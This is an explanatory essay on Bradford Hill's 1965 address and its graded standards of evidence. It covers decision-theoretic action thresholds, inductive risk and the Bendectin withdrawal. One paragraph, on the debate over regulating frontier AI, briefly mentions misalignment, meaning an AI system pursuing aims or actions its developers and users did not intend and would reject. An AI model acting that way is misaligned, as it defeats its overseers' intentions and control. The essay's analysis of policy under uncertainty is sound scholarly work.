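# Bradford Hill on how much evidence action requires, and the dispute over regulating AI

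## What Bradford Hill argued in 1965

Austin Bradford Hill (1897–1991) was an English statistician and epidemiologist. On 14 January 1965 he gave the presidential address at the first meeting of a new Section of Occupational Medicine at the Royal Society of Medicine in London. The Society printed it that May as *The Environment and Disease* (1965). Hill spent most of the address on how to tell whether something in the environment causes an illness, and the last few paragraphs on how strong the evidence has to be before anyone acts on it. He answered that this depends on the consequences of a mistake, and that incomplete science does not justify ignoring what people already know. People now disagree about the same question in artificial intelligence, where some want governments to regulate before anyone has demonstrated a catastrophic danger and others want them to wait.

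Hill was not a doctor, though he had wanted to be one. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, he volunteered as a naval pilot in 1916, developed tuberculosis, went home in 1917 not expected to live, and studied economics by correspondence while recovering in bed. He later worked on the trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, reported in 1948. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, it is generally considered the first randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the treatment. In 1950 he and Richard Doll published a study linking cigarettes with lung cancer. Their opponents included the eminent statistician Ronald Fisher. According to Wakeford (2015), in *Association and causation in epidemiology*, this dispute drove Hill to work out how to interpret such findings.

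### Association and causation

A and B are associated if, in the records, people exposed to A get B more often than chance would explain. Causation requires more than this. Hill said he had neither the wish nor the skill to philosophise about its meaning, but he gave it a working one. For him, the decisive question was whether changing A would change how often B occurs. If reducing the dust in a workshop would reduce coughing, the dust is a cause in the sense that matters to a factory doctor, even if nobody yet knows how it affects the lung.

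Associations mislead in several ways. In an example Hill borrowed from a colleague, researchers ask hospital patients with ulcers and hospital patients with hernias whether they have had a recent domestic crisis. A man whose wife left him last week must still go to hospital at once with a perforated ulcer, but he might stay at home for a while with a hernia. The researchers will therefore find more recent crises among the ulcer patients even if crises never cause ulcers, and repeating the study in the same way will repeat the error. Besides this kind of bias, Wakeford lists chance and confounding, in which another factor accompanies the suspected cause and distorts the result.

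A randomised trial deals with most of these problems. But it would be unethical to deliberately expose workers to a suspected poison, so epidemiologists have to rely on observing people in ordinary life. Lucas and McMichael argue in *Association or causation* that causation is always inferred from observations, even in experiments, and can never be finally proved. Anyone who literally waited for such proof before acting would therefore never act.

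To help with the inference, Hill offered nine "viewpoints" (strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy), but he denied that they were hard-and-fast rules. He then criticized the use of significance tests, which measure how easily chance alone could have produced a result. He thought people relied on them so heavily that they were losing the ability "to take reasonable decisions whatever the value of P". His next section was headed "The Case for Action".

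### "The Case for Action"

Hill's discussion of action takes up well under a page. He began by saying that, on scientific grounds, nobody should consider what follows from a verdict of causation, and that the judgement should be "utterly independent of what hangs upon it - or who hangs because of it". Decades earlier he had found that workers in the dusty cardrooms of Lancashire cotton mills suffered over three times as much respiratory illness as other workers in the same mills, and that figure does not depend on whether the remedy is an extractor fan or closing the mill.

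Bradford Hill also considered what a decision involves in a more practical sense. In occupational medicine, he said, the aim is usually to remove a cause and so reduce death or disease. He argued that when we consider taking such action, we are almost bound to bring in "differential standards before we convict".

His examples show three levels of evidence needed for action. On "relatively slight evidence" we might restrict a drug for morning sickness in pregnant women. If the suspicion is wrong, no great harm follows, since the woman and the pharmaceutical industry "will doubtless survive". On "fair evidence" we might replace a probably carcinogenic industrial oil with a harmless one in a limited environment, without great injustice if we are mistaken. But we would need "very strong evidence" before making people heat their homes with a fuel they dislike or give up the cigarettes, fats and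 sugar they enjoy.

The harm done by a false alarm, meaning action against a hazard that is not real, rises from the first example to the last. The opposite error is a missed hazard, meaning a failure to act against one that is real. Hill's point is that the evidence threshold, the strength of evidence at which a given action becomes justified, rises as false alarms become more harmful. He did not quantify the threshold, but decision theory has a formula for it.

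In Hill's oil example, a substitute exists and the change happens in a limited environment, so the burden of acting is already small. In the third grade, he wanted very strong evidence "before we made people" change their habits. The word "made" is important because he was talking about compelling a great many people, in their own homes. He did not ask for very strong evidence before *advising* anyone to stop smoking, and by his reasoning the same studies could justify a warning without justifying a ban.

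Hill also saw that people could abuse the demand for very strong evidence, and he added emphatically that it does not mean crossing every t, "and swords with every critic, before we act". Earlier in the address he had described one such critic, the man in the armchair who answers the smoking figures with "you can't prove it, there may be such a feature", meaning some unknown trait that goes with smoking and really causes the cancer. Hill replied that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and heavy smokers at twenty to thirty times. A hidden trait would have to follow smoking very closely to produce those ratios, so it ought to be easy to detect. If nobody could find it or reasonably infer a specific one, Hill saw no reason to accept the objection.

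"Convict" is ambiguous. It could mean concluding that A causes B or taking action against A. On the first meaning, Hill made the scientific verdict depend on the stakes a few lines after saying it should not. David Gee, in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, quotes the three grades with approval, and later cites Hill in support of the view that committees assessing a risk may need to consider the consequences of their judgements as well as causation. That view is hard to reconcile with Hill's statement that on scientific grounds "we should do no such thing". Gee's reading has some support, since Hill did speak of considering the consequences "in passing from association to causation". Still, the text makes most sense as describing two judgements: scientists say how strong the evidence is, and whoever has to act decides whether it is strong enough for the action at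 hand. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* gives the example of a government that might ban a not very important food additive on weak evidence of harm, without concluding that the additive causes harm.

### Two claims that need separating

After describing the three grades, Hill made the remarks that later writers like to quote. He said that all scientific work is incomplete and that advancing knowledge may upset any of it. But he said this does not give us "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have", or to put off the action that it appears to demand at the time.

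Hill's example of incomplete knowledge was a nickel refinery in South Wales. Among about a thousand of its workers and pensioners, sixteen died of lung cancer between 1929 and 1938, compared with about one expected from national death rates. Eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, compared with an expected number below one. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, and until shortly before Hill wrote, animal experiments had given no clue. He doubted that any of his colleagues would hesitate to accept the figures as proof of a grave industrial hazard.

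Hill argued that incomplete evidence does not justify ignoring what we know, and that the standard of evidence should vary with the consequences of error. People often treat these as one claim, but neither follows from the other.

A factory inspector could fully accept Hill's claim about incompleteness but reject his claim about costs. She might use one standard for every decision, such as that a hazard must be more likely than not, and act the same day the evidence meets it, without waiting for further research. She would then outlaw cigarettes on the same strength of evidence she would need to restrict a nausea drug.

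A ministry could vary its standard of evidence with the stakes but count only finished research programmes. It would require a short programme for a cheap measure and a long one for an expensive measure, and its officials would disregard any results until the final report arrived. Such a ministry would have differential standards, but it would also be ignoring existing knowledge, which Hill said nobody was free to do.

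Hill's famous sentences do not by themselves establish when to act. Whether knowledge "appears to demand" action depends on a standard, which Hill supplies in the three grades. Someone who thinks the evidence is thin and the remedy ruinous can accept everything he wrote about incompleteness and still oppose acting. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment presents the sentences as an echo of the precautionary principle, the family of rules under which lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm. "Echo" is about right, but "the knowledge we already have" also includes what people know about the costs of acting, and any evidence that the hazard is small.

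### The world ending tonight

Hill ended with a joke. He quoted Robert Browning's question, "Who knows but the world may end tonight?", and replied that this was true, but that on the available evidence most of us get ready to commute on the 8.30 the next day.

The line comes from Browning's poem "The Last Ride Together", which the poetry archive Kalliope reproduces. The speaker is a rejected lover whose mistress has agreed to one last ride with him. He almost hopes the world will end that night, because she would be beside him. Hill set this context aside and took the question literally. Nobody can rule out that the world will end tonight, but people still set the alarm because they go by the evidence they have. The joke comes straight after the sentences on incomplete science and is aimed at critics who block action because a finding might be wrong. That possibility exists for any finding,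 and on its own it is no better a reason to shelve one than the possible end of the world is to miss the train.

The bare possibility in Hill's joke is a catastrophe, though he did not remark on this, and his commuter disregards it and carries on as usual. The joke therefore doesn't support drastic measures against a disaster that is merely conceivable. It doesn't count against measures for which there is some evidence either, because the commuter decides only "on available evidence". Hill never asked how small the probability of a total loss has to be before a sensible person may disregard it.

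### How later readers took it

Few people paid attention to any of this for a long time. Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, pointed out that one of the most cited papers in health research owed its fame to a checklist of causal "criteria", a word Hill never used, while its last page and a half went largely ignored. They drew five lessons from the address:

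- A statistically significant result is not the same as a substantial association.
- Association does not prove causation.
- A precise figure can still be wrong, because not all error is random.
- Evidence or belief that a causal relationship exists is not enough to show that anyone should act.
- Uncertainty about whether it exists is not enough to show that nobody should.

Phillips and Goodman thought the last of these might be the most important unlearned lesson in health decisions. They argued that leaving things as they are is also a decision, and that people can make the best decision available with what they know now. They imagined an easily replaced chemical with an honestly assessed 50-50 chance of being a health hazard. If regulators were willing to ban it on those odds, researchers would gain nothing by massaging their data to make the danger look slightly more or less certain.

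Phillips and Goodman warned against reading modern decision theory into Hill's address. He had studied economics and clearly wanted people to weigh costs and benefits, but decision theory was young in 1965 and he used none of its terms. They also thought his morning-sickness example was so badly chosen that it may have helped to obscure his message, since he dismissed what the women themselves might prefer and simply asserted that no great harm was at stake. A more general weakness is that Hill ranked evidence as "slight", "fair" or "very strong" but gave no way of telling which word a given body of evidence deserves.

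They also didn't want advocates of precaution to claim Hill's support. In their view, precautionary principles typically restrict something until it is proven harmless, which repeats the old mistake of demanding proof, with the default reversed. That criticism is fair for such rules, but it doesn't apply to Gee's version, which asks for an appropriate strength of evidence and a weighing of the pros and cons of acting and not acting. Hill's three grades fit a rule like Gee's quite well, but they don't support a demand for proof of safety.

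Rosner (2015), a historian of public health who also testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over industrial pollution, explained the morning-sickness example differently. He thought Hill had in mind thalidomide, the drug that had recently caused severe birth defects, and had set a low standard of evidence because "even if the chance is slight, the risk is great". But Hill's stated reason was that a mistaken restriction would do little harm. He mentioned thalidomide earlier in the address, under analogy, where he said that after thalidomide and rubella we would accept slighter evidence against another drug, or another viral disease, in pregnancy. This is a third reason for accepting weaker evidence. Regardless of how much harm a mistake would do, past disasters raise the prior probability of a new one, meaning how likely the hazard seemed before the new evidence came in.

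The drug example fits any of the explanations, since the small burden of a restriction, the terrible harm and the bad precedent all favour acting early. The cigarette example is more informative. Lung cancer is about as grave as a harm can be, yet Hill still asked for very strong evidence before making people stop smoking, because they like it. By his wording, then, the gravity of a harm does not by itself reduce the evidence required. Still, it would be strange if gravity counted for nothing, and Rosner includes it where Hill's wording does not. Neither of them says how to weigh the gravity of the harm against the burden of the remedy when both are very large.

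Artificial intelligence is a case of that kind, at least as the two sides describe it. They argue mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One worry is dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as substantial help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. Another is misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Those who favour early regulation think the losses could be so large and so hard to reverse that governments should act on evidence well short of a demonstration. Others think governments should wait until someone has demonstrated a catastrophic capability or serious misalignment, because rules based on guesswork would sacrifice real benefits and might target the wrong danger. Supporters of early regulation can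 quote Hill on incomplete science, while those who would wait can quote him on the very strong evidence he wanted before making people give up what they like.

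## How the costs of error set the evidence needed

Decision theory offers a formula for Hill's evidence threshold that can be derived in a few lines of algebra. Suppose an official has to choose between acting against a suspected hazard and leaving things as they are. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, given everything the official knows.

### The threshold formula

If the official acts and the hazard is not real, she has raised a false alarm, which costs F. The chance of this is 1 − p. If she does nothing and the hazard is real, she has missed it, which costs M, and the chance of that is p. Multiplying each cost by its probability gives an expected cost, roughly the average over many similar decisions. She should act when the expected cost of doing nothing is the larger of the two:

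p × M > (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the evidence threshold, written p*:

p* = F / (F + M)

She should act whenever p is above p*. If the two errors are equally bad, p* is one half, and if a missed hazard is nine times as bad as a false alarm, p* is one tenth.

Page (1983), in *On the Meaning of the Preponderance Test in Judicial Regulation*, worked through a case very close to Hill's morning-sickness drug. Ten million pregnant women take an antinausea drug, and each gets relief worth $30 more than the drug costs to make and sell. Withdrawing it if it is safe would therefore cost $300 million. If the drug causes birth defects, 1,000 children will suffer harm that Page values at $1 million each, or $1 billion in all. Keeping it on the market would then cost a net $700 million, because the women would still get their $300 million of relief. Withdrawal therefore has the lower expected cost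 once the probability that the drug causes birth defects exceeds 300 / (300 + 700), or 30%.

F and M add up to the $1 billion loss that withdrawal would avert, so p* also equals the cost of acting divided by the loss averted. Giving up $300 million to remove a 30% chance of losing $1 billion breaks even, and at any higher probability it is worthwhile. This simpler formula assumes that acting costs the same whether or not the hazard is real. If the costs differ, F / (F + M) still holds.

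Acting may avert only part of the loss. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) accounts for this by multiplying the harm of a disease by the share of it that treatment prevents. Suppose half the birth defects in Page's example would happen anyway, because women would switch to a similar drug. Withdrawal would then avert only $500 million, and the threshold would double to 60%. If a remedy costs more than the loss it could avert, p* is above 1 and no evidence is strong enough to justify it. Page accepted this consequence, and thought it may sometimes be right not to hold a manufacturer liable for a drug that certainly causes birth defects, if the drug's benefits outweigh that harm.

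A low threshold also means acting against many harmless things. Page imagined 1,000 cases like the antinausea drug. In 300 of them the evidence is weak and the probability of harm is 10%, in 500 it is 40%, and in 200 it is 80%. A court with a 30% threshold would act in the last 700 cases and should expect 340 false alarms and 30 missed hazards. A court that waited until harm was more likely than not would act in only 200 cases, with 40 false alarms and 230 missed hazards. It would make 100 fewer mistakes, but under the costs Page assigned, they would total $173 billion instead of $123 billion. Judging a regulator by its number of false alarms ignores what each kind of mistake costs.

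### The same rule in medicine and law

Doctors arrived at this formula before Page did. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from rural Burkina Faso, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the threshold into clinical decision-making in 1975. They concluded that a doctor should treat a disease without further information once its probability reaches 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. This is the same threshold, with B in place of M and H in place of F.

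Doctors often behave roughly this way without doing the calculation. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of a doctor who may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a third choice, ordering a test first, so the decision also depends on the value of waiting for more evidence.

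However, doctors have never widely adopted the formula. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the thresholds it produces often seem implausibly far from those doctors use. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, blame the need to put a number on every cost in advance. Using the formula for a preventive mastectomy, for example, would mean deciding how many dollars or months of life the operation is worth to the woman who has it.

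Their solution is to run the formula backwards, starting from the probability and working out how much worse failing to treat would have to be than treating needlessly. Action is justified when M/F is greater than (1 − p)/p. In one of their cases, a healthy 40-year-old woman has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues thought that failing to treat was probably worse, but not 16 times worse, so they advised watching and waiting. They could decide this without putting a value on either mistake. This is a more practical way to use the formula in policy too, since people who could never agree on how bad a birth defect is may still agree that it is more than 16 times as bad as a month of nausea.

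The legal scholar John Kaplan analyzed standards of proof in a similar way in 1968. According to course notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, he proposed that a jury should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. An old saying holds that it is better that ten guilty people go free than that one innocent person suffers. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is about 91%. In civil cases the usual standard is anything over 50%, which would be right if the two errors were equally bad.

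Page thought people believed the two mistakes were equally bad because they looked only at the parties in court. If a mother sues over a birth defect for $1 million, a wrong verdict costs one side or the other $1 million. But manufacturers also use the verdict to decide what to do about similar drugs, and there the two mistakes cost $300 million and $700 million. He also warned against simply adopting the more believable expert's number. If the mother's side puts the probability of harm at 80%, the company's side puts it at 20%, and the court finds the company very slightly more convincing, the court's own estimate should be around 45%, which is still well above the 30% threshold.

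Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, makes a related criticism of the 50% standard, which ignores consequences. He thinks it is badly suited to decisions about future conduct, such as licensing a nuclear power station or approving a drug, and he presumes that regulators don't use it. But he limits the formula to cases in which a decision directly allows or stops something, and derives a different rule for cases where the main purpose is to deter harm. Many real decisions are a mixture. For example, approving or refusing one drug also affects which drugs companies develop.

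Another limit is moral, because Kaplan's formula adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. According to the MIT notes, the formula does not require anyone to be a utilitarian, but it does require putting numbers on harms and comparing one person's harm with another's. This is uncomfortable when the harm from a false alarm falls on one person, as when a court restricts someone because of a crime he might commit. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) discusses such preventive criminal sanctions. Hill may have had a similar concern, since he said the switch to a safer oil could go ahead "without too much injustice" if the suspicion proved wrong, and injustice depends on who is harmed as well as on how much.

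### From probability to evidence

Hill wrote about strength of evidence, but p* is a probability, which depends on the prior as well as the evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence alone. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hazard is real than if it is not. In one of Kaplow's examples, a piece of evidence would turn up in only 1 in 100 harmful cases and 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 10, which makes it fairly strong evidence even though it is rare in harmful cases.

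To combine the evidence with the prior probability, it helps to use odds. A prior of 5% is the same as odds of 19 to 1 against the hazard. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, says to multiply the odds in favour of the hazard by the likelihood ratio. The official should act when the resulting odds are greater than F/M, which is the threshold p* expressed as odds. The evidence is therefore strong enough when

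likelihood ratio > (F/M) × (prior odds against the hazard)

Kaplow derives the same rule for deciding when to prohibit something.

The likelihood ratio is easy to confuse with the P value of significance tests, which Hill complained about. Researchers commonly call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time. Goldberg, in *Epidemiological Uncertainty, Causation, and Drug Product Liability*, says lawyers sometimes misread this as meaning that scientists are 95% certain of the cause. Suppose a type of study gives a significant result for 80% of real hazards and 5% of harmless substances. A significant result then has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16. If the prior probability of a hazard was 5%, the result moves the odds against a hazard from 19:1 to 19:16. The probability of a hazard is then about 46%, so the substance is still more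 likely to be harmless than not.

Even that estimate is generous, because it accounts only for chance and not for the other errors that Phillips and Goodman warned about. If confounding or a skewed choice of subjects made another 15% of harmless substances look dangerous, the likelihood ratio would fall from 16 to 4, and the probability of a real hazard would be about 17%.

### Hill's three grades in numbers

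Hill gave no figures for his examples, so the costs below and the 5% prior are invented to illustrate how the formula behaves. They are not estimates of how dangerous anything was.

| Hill's example | F : M | Threshold p* | Likelihood ratio needed, with a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting a morning-sickness drug | 1 : 99 | 1% | about 0.2 |
| Replacing an industrial oil | 1 : 9 | 10% | about 2 |
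| Making people change their fuel, cigarettes or diet | 9 : 1 | 90% | 171 |

The cases fall in the order Hill wanted. Acting against cigarettes requires evidence about 80 times as strong as acting against the oil does, although both cases start from the same 5% probability of harm.

For the oil, a single study with a likelihood ratio of 16 is more than enough, even if an allowance for bias cuts the ratio to 4. For cigarettes, both ratios are far too low. Two studies with a ratio of 16 would be enough, because the ratios multiply to 256, but only if the second study could not be wrong for the same reason as the first. Repeating the comparison of ulcer and hernia patients would therefore add almost nothing. Hill said he would put a good deal of weight on similar results "reached in quite different ways", which are less likely to share an error.

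A ratio below 1, as for the morning-sickness drug, means evidence that favours safety. The drug's 5% prior is already above the 1% threshold, so the official should restrict it before anyone has studied it, and should lift the restriction only if the evidence favours safety by more than about five to one. Hill asked for slight evidence before restricting the drug, but these numbers require none. An official who applied the same numbers to every new drug would keep pregnant women from taking any of them until someone had shown it to be safe, which is the kind of rule that Phillips and Goodman objected to.

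The trouble comes from the tiny value of F. Hill asserted that no great harm would follow from a mistake, and the 1:99 ratio assumes he was right. Page included the value of the women's relief, at $30 each, and got a ratio of 3:7. With the same 5% prior, Page's ratio requires a likelihood ratio of about 8, roughly forty times what 1:99 requires. How strong the evidence against this drug must be therefore depends heavily on how bad one thinks it is to leave a pregnant woman nauseous.

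Hill's wording left it unclear whether the gravity of a harm should count alongside the burden of the remedy. In the formula both count, since a graver harm raises M and lowers the threshold. But p* depends only on the ratio of F to M, so it stays the same if both become a thousand times larger. When two sides each describe an enormous loss, we therefore have to compare the losses, although it is debatable whether expected loss is still a good guide when M is the loss of nearly everything. Hill's smoking example is hard to reconcile with the formula, because the invented 9:1 ratio for cigarettes implausibly makes a needless ban nine times as bad as failing to prevent a great many deaths from lung cancer.

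### Higher stakes and a higher prior

The required likelihood ratio depends on F/M and the prior odds, and a change in either can make weaker evidence sufficient. People who call for early action often fail to distinguish between the two.

Hill would accept slighter evidence after thalidomide and rubella because those cases had made it more plausible that another drug or virus could cause birth defects. The stakes had not changed, since birth defects were just as bad before thalidomide.

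Suppose that before thalidomide the prior probability that a new drug was harmful was 1%, and that a missed hazard was considered 9 times as bad as a false alarm (F:M of 1:9). Restricting the drug is then justified once the probability of harm reaches 10%, which requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11. If thalidomide raises the prior to 5%, the threshold stays at 10% and a ratio of about 2 is enough. A ratio of about 2 is also enough if the prior stays at 1% but people come to think a missed hazard is 47 times as bad as a false alarm, because the threshold falls to about 2%. The same modest study justifies a restriction in either case. But in the first case the official thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the drug is harmful, whereas in the second she may restrict a drug she thinks has only a 3% chance of being harmful.

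Different evidence would change the two officials' minds. A chemist could answer the first by showing that the new drug is nothing like thalidomide. That would do much less to persuade the second, who was never very suspicious of the drug. She would need evidence that the birth defects are milder than she feared, or that women need the drug more than she thought. If an advocate for restriction says only "remember thalidomide", an opponent can't tell which kind of reply is relevant.

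People can also count the same thing twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that this happens in medicine when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent. For example, a patient who has had one blood clot may have another. If "disease" means a tendency to clot, p is the chance that he has the tendency, and M has to allow for the many people with the tendency who never clot again. If "disease" means a second clot, p is the chance of that clot and M is the whole harm it does. Either definition works, but combining the low chance of a clot from one with the reduced harm from the other discounts the danger twice, and combining the higher figure from each exaggerates it. Anyone assessing a hazard therefore needs to specify whether p is the probability that something is dangerous or the probability that the disaster happens.

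### Whether scientists can ignore the consequences

So far we have assumed that the official gets p, or at least the likelihood ratio, from someone who worked it out without considering F and M. Hill insisted that evidence should be judged this way, independently of the consequences. Twelve years earlier, the American philosopher Richard Rudner had argued that this is impossible.

Rudner made his case in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), and Henschen sets out the argument in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. To accept one, a scientist has to decide that its probability is high enough. That decision requires a value judgement, because how high is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job. The philosopher Carl Hempel later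 named the problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on evidence that doesn't settle it.

Wavell quotes two of Rudner's examples. We would want a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would settle for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and how they had decided that this was confident enough.

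Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that the scientist's job is to say how probable hypotheses are, not to accept or reject them. He pointed out that a single hypothesis bears on many decisions with different costs, so no one level of probability could be high enough for all of them. In Hill's case, one factory can switch to a harmless oil tomorrow, while another would have to close. A scientist who announces that the oil "is" carcinogenic has chosen a threshold for both. If she says the probability is 30%, each owner, or whoever regulates them, can compare it with a threshold that suits their factory.

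Jeffrey's proposal makes Hill's separation exact. The scientist supplies p, and the person who has to act supplies p*. Rudner had anticipated this proposal and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%. His answer is not very convincing, because she is stating how strongly the evidence supports something, and she can do that without first deciding that she is sure enough of her figure.

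Heather Douglas made a better objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), arguing that scientists make decisions about error long before anyone states a conclusion, while they are choosing methods and describing what they see. Her main example was research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue from exposed rats reported different numbers of tumours, because some slides are borderline. A pathologist who counts the borderline slides as tumours will produce more false alarms, and one who leaves them out will miss more real hazards. That choice affects any probability a statistician later calculates from the counts.

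The effect could easily decide whether the factory replaces its oil. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a strict reading of the slides gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and a lenient reading gives 3. Replacing the oil in the table requires a ratio of about 2, so the factory will replace it only if the pathologist read the doubtful slides leniently. The official who set the threshold may never learn that any slides were doubtful.

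Gregor Betz defended the older ideal in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) by arguing that scientists can hedge. They don't have to choose between the strict and the lenient reading if they report both, give a range, or say what follows on each assumption. With enough hedging, he said, the claim that remains is beyond reasonable doubt, as secure as the everyday facts that people rely on whatever is at stake, so scientists can assert it without weighing the consequences of error. In the example, the pathologist would report that the likelihood ratio is between 1.5 and 3, depending on how one reads the borderline slides.

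This is a good reply, and it describes what careful scientific committees try to do. But the range extends both below and above the ratio of 2 that the official needs, so she has to decide how much weight each reading deserves, probably knowing less about rat livers than the pathologist does. Real studies also involve more than one such choice. Five choices with two options each produce 32 possible results, and somebody has to decide which ones go in the summary. Scientists can hedge the choices they notice, but a pathologist may classify hundreds of slides without thinking of any of them as a decision about risk. And if a mistake would be serious enough, people may reasonably doubt things they would otherwise take for granted.

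Hill's separation of evidence from consequences still holds in a weaker form. Douglas allowed scientists to use values to decide how much evidence to demand but not, at this stage, as reasons to accept a claim. Hill's joke about "who hangs because of it" is right in this sense, since the prospect of a man hanging is a good reason to check the evidence again but is not evidence that he is innocent. But "utterly independent" is too strong, because the consequences can properly affect how scientists handle doubtful cases. People who rely on those scientists need to know how they resolved such cases.

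Choices like the pathologist's matter less when the evidence is overwhelming. Hill reported his results on the Lancashire cotton workers in 36 tables with no significance tests, because most of the differences were so large that he thought a test could add nothing. A different method would hardly have hidden a threefold excess of respiratory illness. Such choices matter most when the evidence is close to the threshold, as it often will be for an official who is prepared to act on slight or fair evidence.

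## How Hill's own examples turned out

To use the formula, an official has to know F, the harm a false alarm would do. Hill assumed that people could judge this before they acted. He thought that needlessly restricting a morning-sickness drug would do no great harm and that needlessly changing an oil would do not much injustice, but that people would resent losing a fuel or a cigarette they liked. Events after 1965 tested his judgement about the drug. Britain had already changed its mill oils and much of its household fuel by the time he spoke.

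### Bendectin

American doctors began prescribing Bendectin, known in Britain as Debendox, in 1956. It combined an antihistamine, vitamin B6 and, until 1976, the antispasmodic dicyclomine, which turned out to do nothing for nausea. At the drug's peak, as many as a quarter of pregnant women in the United States took it, according to *FDA Approval of Doxylamine–Pyridoxine Therapy for Use in Pregnancy* (Slaughter, Hearns-Stokes and colleagues, 2014). *Measuring Drug Effectiveness by Default* (Neutel and Johansen, 1995) puts the total at up to 33 million pregnancies.

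From the late 1960s, doctors wrote to medical journals about women who had taken Bendectin and whose babies had birth defects. Such reports are very weak evidence when a drug is so common. Brent (1995), in *Bendectin*, calculated that 30 million pregnancies would produce about 10,000 babies with missing or shortened limbs and 240,000 with heart defects even if no mother took the drug. But people remembered thalidomide, newspapers ran the stories, and law firms publicised the claims. The first major lawsuit reached court in January 1980. That September, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, reviewed 13 studies. Eleven had found no association with birth defects, and two suggested a weak one. The advisers agreed unanimously that the data showed no association overall. They still recommended a leaflet for patients and limiting the drug to women whom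 simpler measures had not helped, which is close to the mild restriction Hill had in mind.

In 1983 the manufacturer, Merrell Dow, stopped selling Bendectin. It faced more than 300 lawsuits and said its reasons were financial. Slaughter and colleagues report that its insurance cost $10 million a year, only $3 million less than its total income from the drug. Withdrawing a safe drug would therefore cost the company at most $3 million a year, while losing in court could cost far more. It could sensibly withdraw a drug it believed to be safe, because it did not bear the loss to the women who used it.

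Later studies mostly found no link between Bendectin and birth defects. *Bendectin and birth defects*, by McKeigue, Lamm and colleagues, combined 27 of them. Babies whose mothers took Bendectin in the first three months of pregnancy were 0.95 times as likely to have a malformation as other babies, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.04. A few studies did find a link. Among 31,564 newborns in northern California, three of 58 kinds of malformation were more common after Bendectin, but chance should produce about three such results in 58 comparisons. A 1979 study found heart defects 1.8 times as common after Bendectin, but a 1985 study that shared an author with it found them only 1.09 times as common.

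Hill had pointed out that preventive action can serve as an experiment, because people can see whether the illness becomes rarer afterwards. The withdrawal of Bendectin was such an experiment. If a quarter of pregnant women had been taking a drug that doubled the risk of some defect, that defect should have become a fifth less common once they stopped. Kutcher, Engle and colleagues (2003), in *Bendectin and birth defects*, compared the drug's sales with national records of birth defects for 1970 to 1992 and found no change in birth defects that matched the end of Bendectin use.

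Brent testified for the company's defence in four lawsuits, and he lists Steven Lamm, who worked on both the McKeigue and the Kutcher papers, among the other defence experts. These ties are a reason to read their conclusions carefully, but many different groups did the original studies, and the birth defect records came from a government programme.

Even this much evidence cannot exclude a rare harm. In Page's example, the drug harmed 1,000 children among ten million pregnancies, or 1 in 10,000. In the California study, about 180 in every 10,000 babies not exposed to Bendectin had a major malformation. An increase from 180 to 181 is far too small for 27 studies to detect. It would be much easier to detect if all the extra cases were of one rare type, such as limb defects, which affect about 3 babies in 10,000. The evidence therefore shows that Bendectin did not cause harm on the scale of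 thalidomide, but it could not rule out a harm as rare as the one in Page's example if the extra cases were spread over many kinds of defect.

### What women lost

The harm from losing the drug also has to be counted. Slaughter and colleagues report that American hospital admissions for vomiting in pregnancy rose from 7 per 1,000 live births in 1974–1980 to 15 or 16 in 1981–1987. The rise began before the withdrawal, but Kutcher and colleagues found that use died away gradually from 1980 to 1984, so many women had presumably already given up the drug because of the publicity.

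Neutel and Johansen found that Canadian admissions in 1983 were 37% above the level of the previous three years, and in 1984 they were 50% above it. They put the extra hospital costs for 1983–1987 at about $16 million in Canada and $73 million in the United States. The American figure is nearly $15 million a year, more than the company's total income from Bendectin. However, *The Leading Concerns of American Women with Nausea and Vomiting of Pregnancy* reports no rise in Canada, where doctors went on prescribing the same combination, and a threefold rise in the United States. Trends in admissions also can't establish that the loss of the drug caused the rise, since hospitals may have changed whom they admitted.

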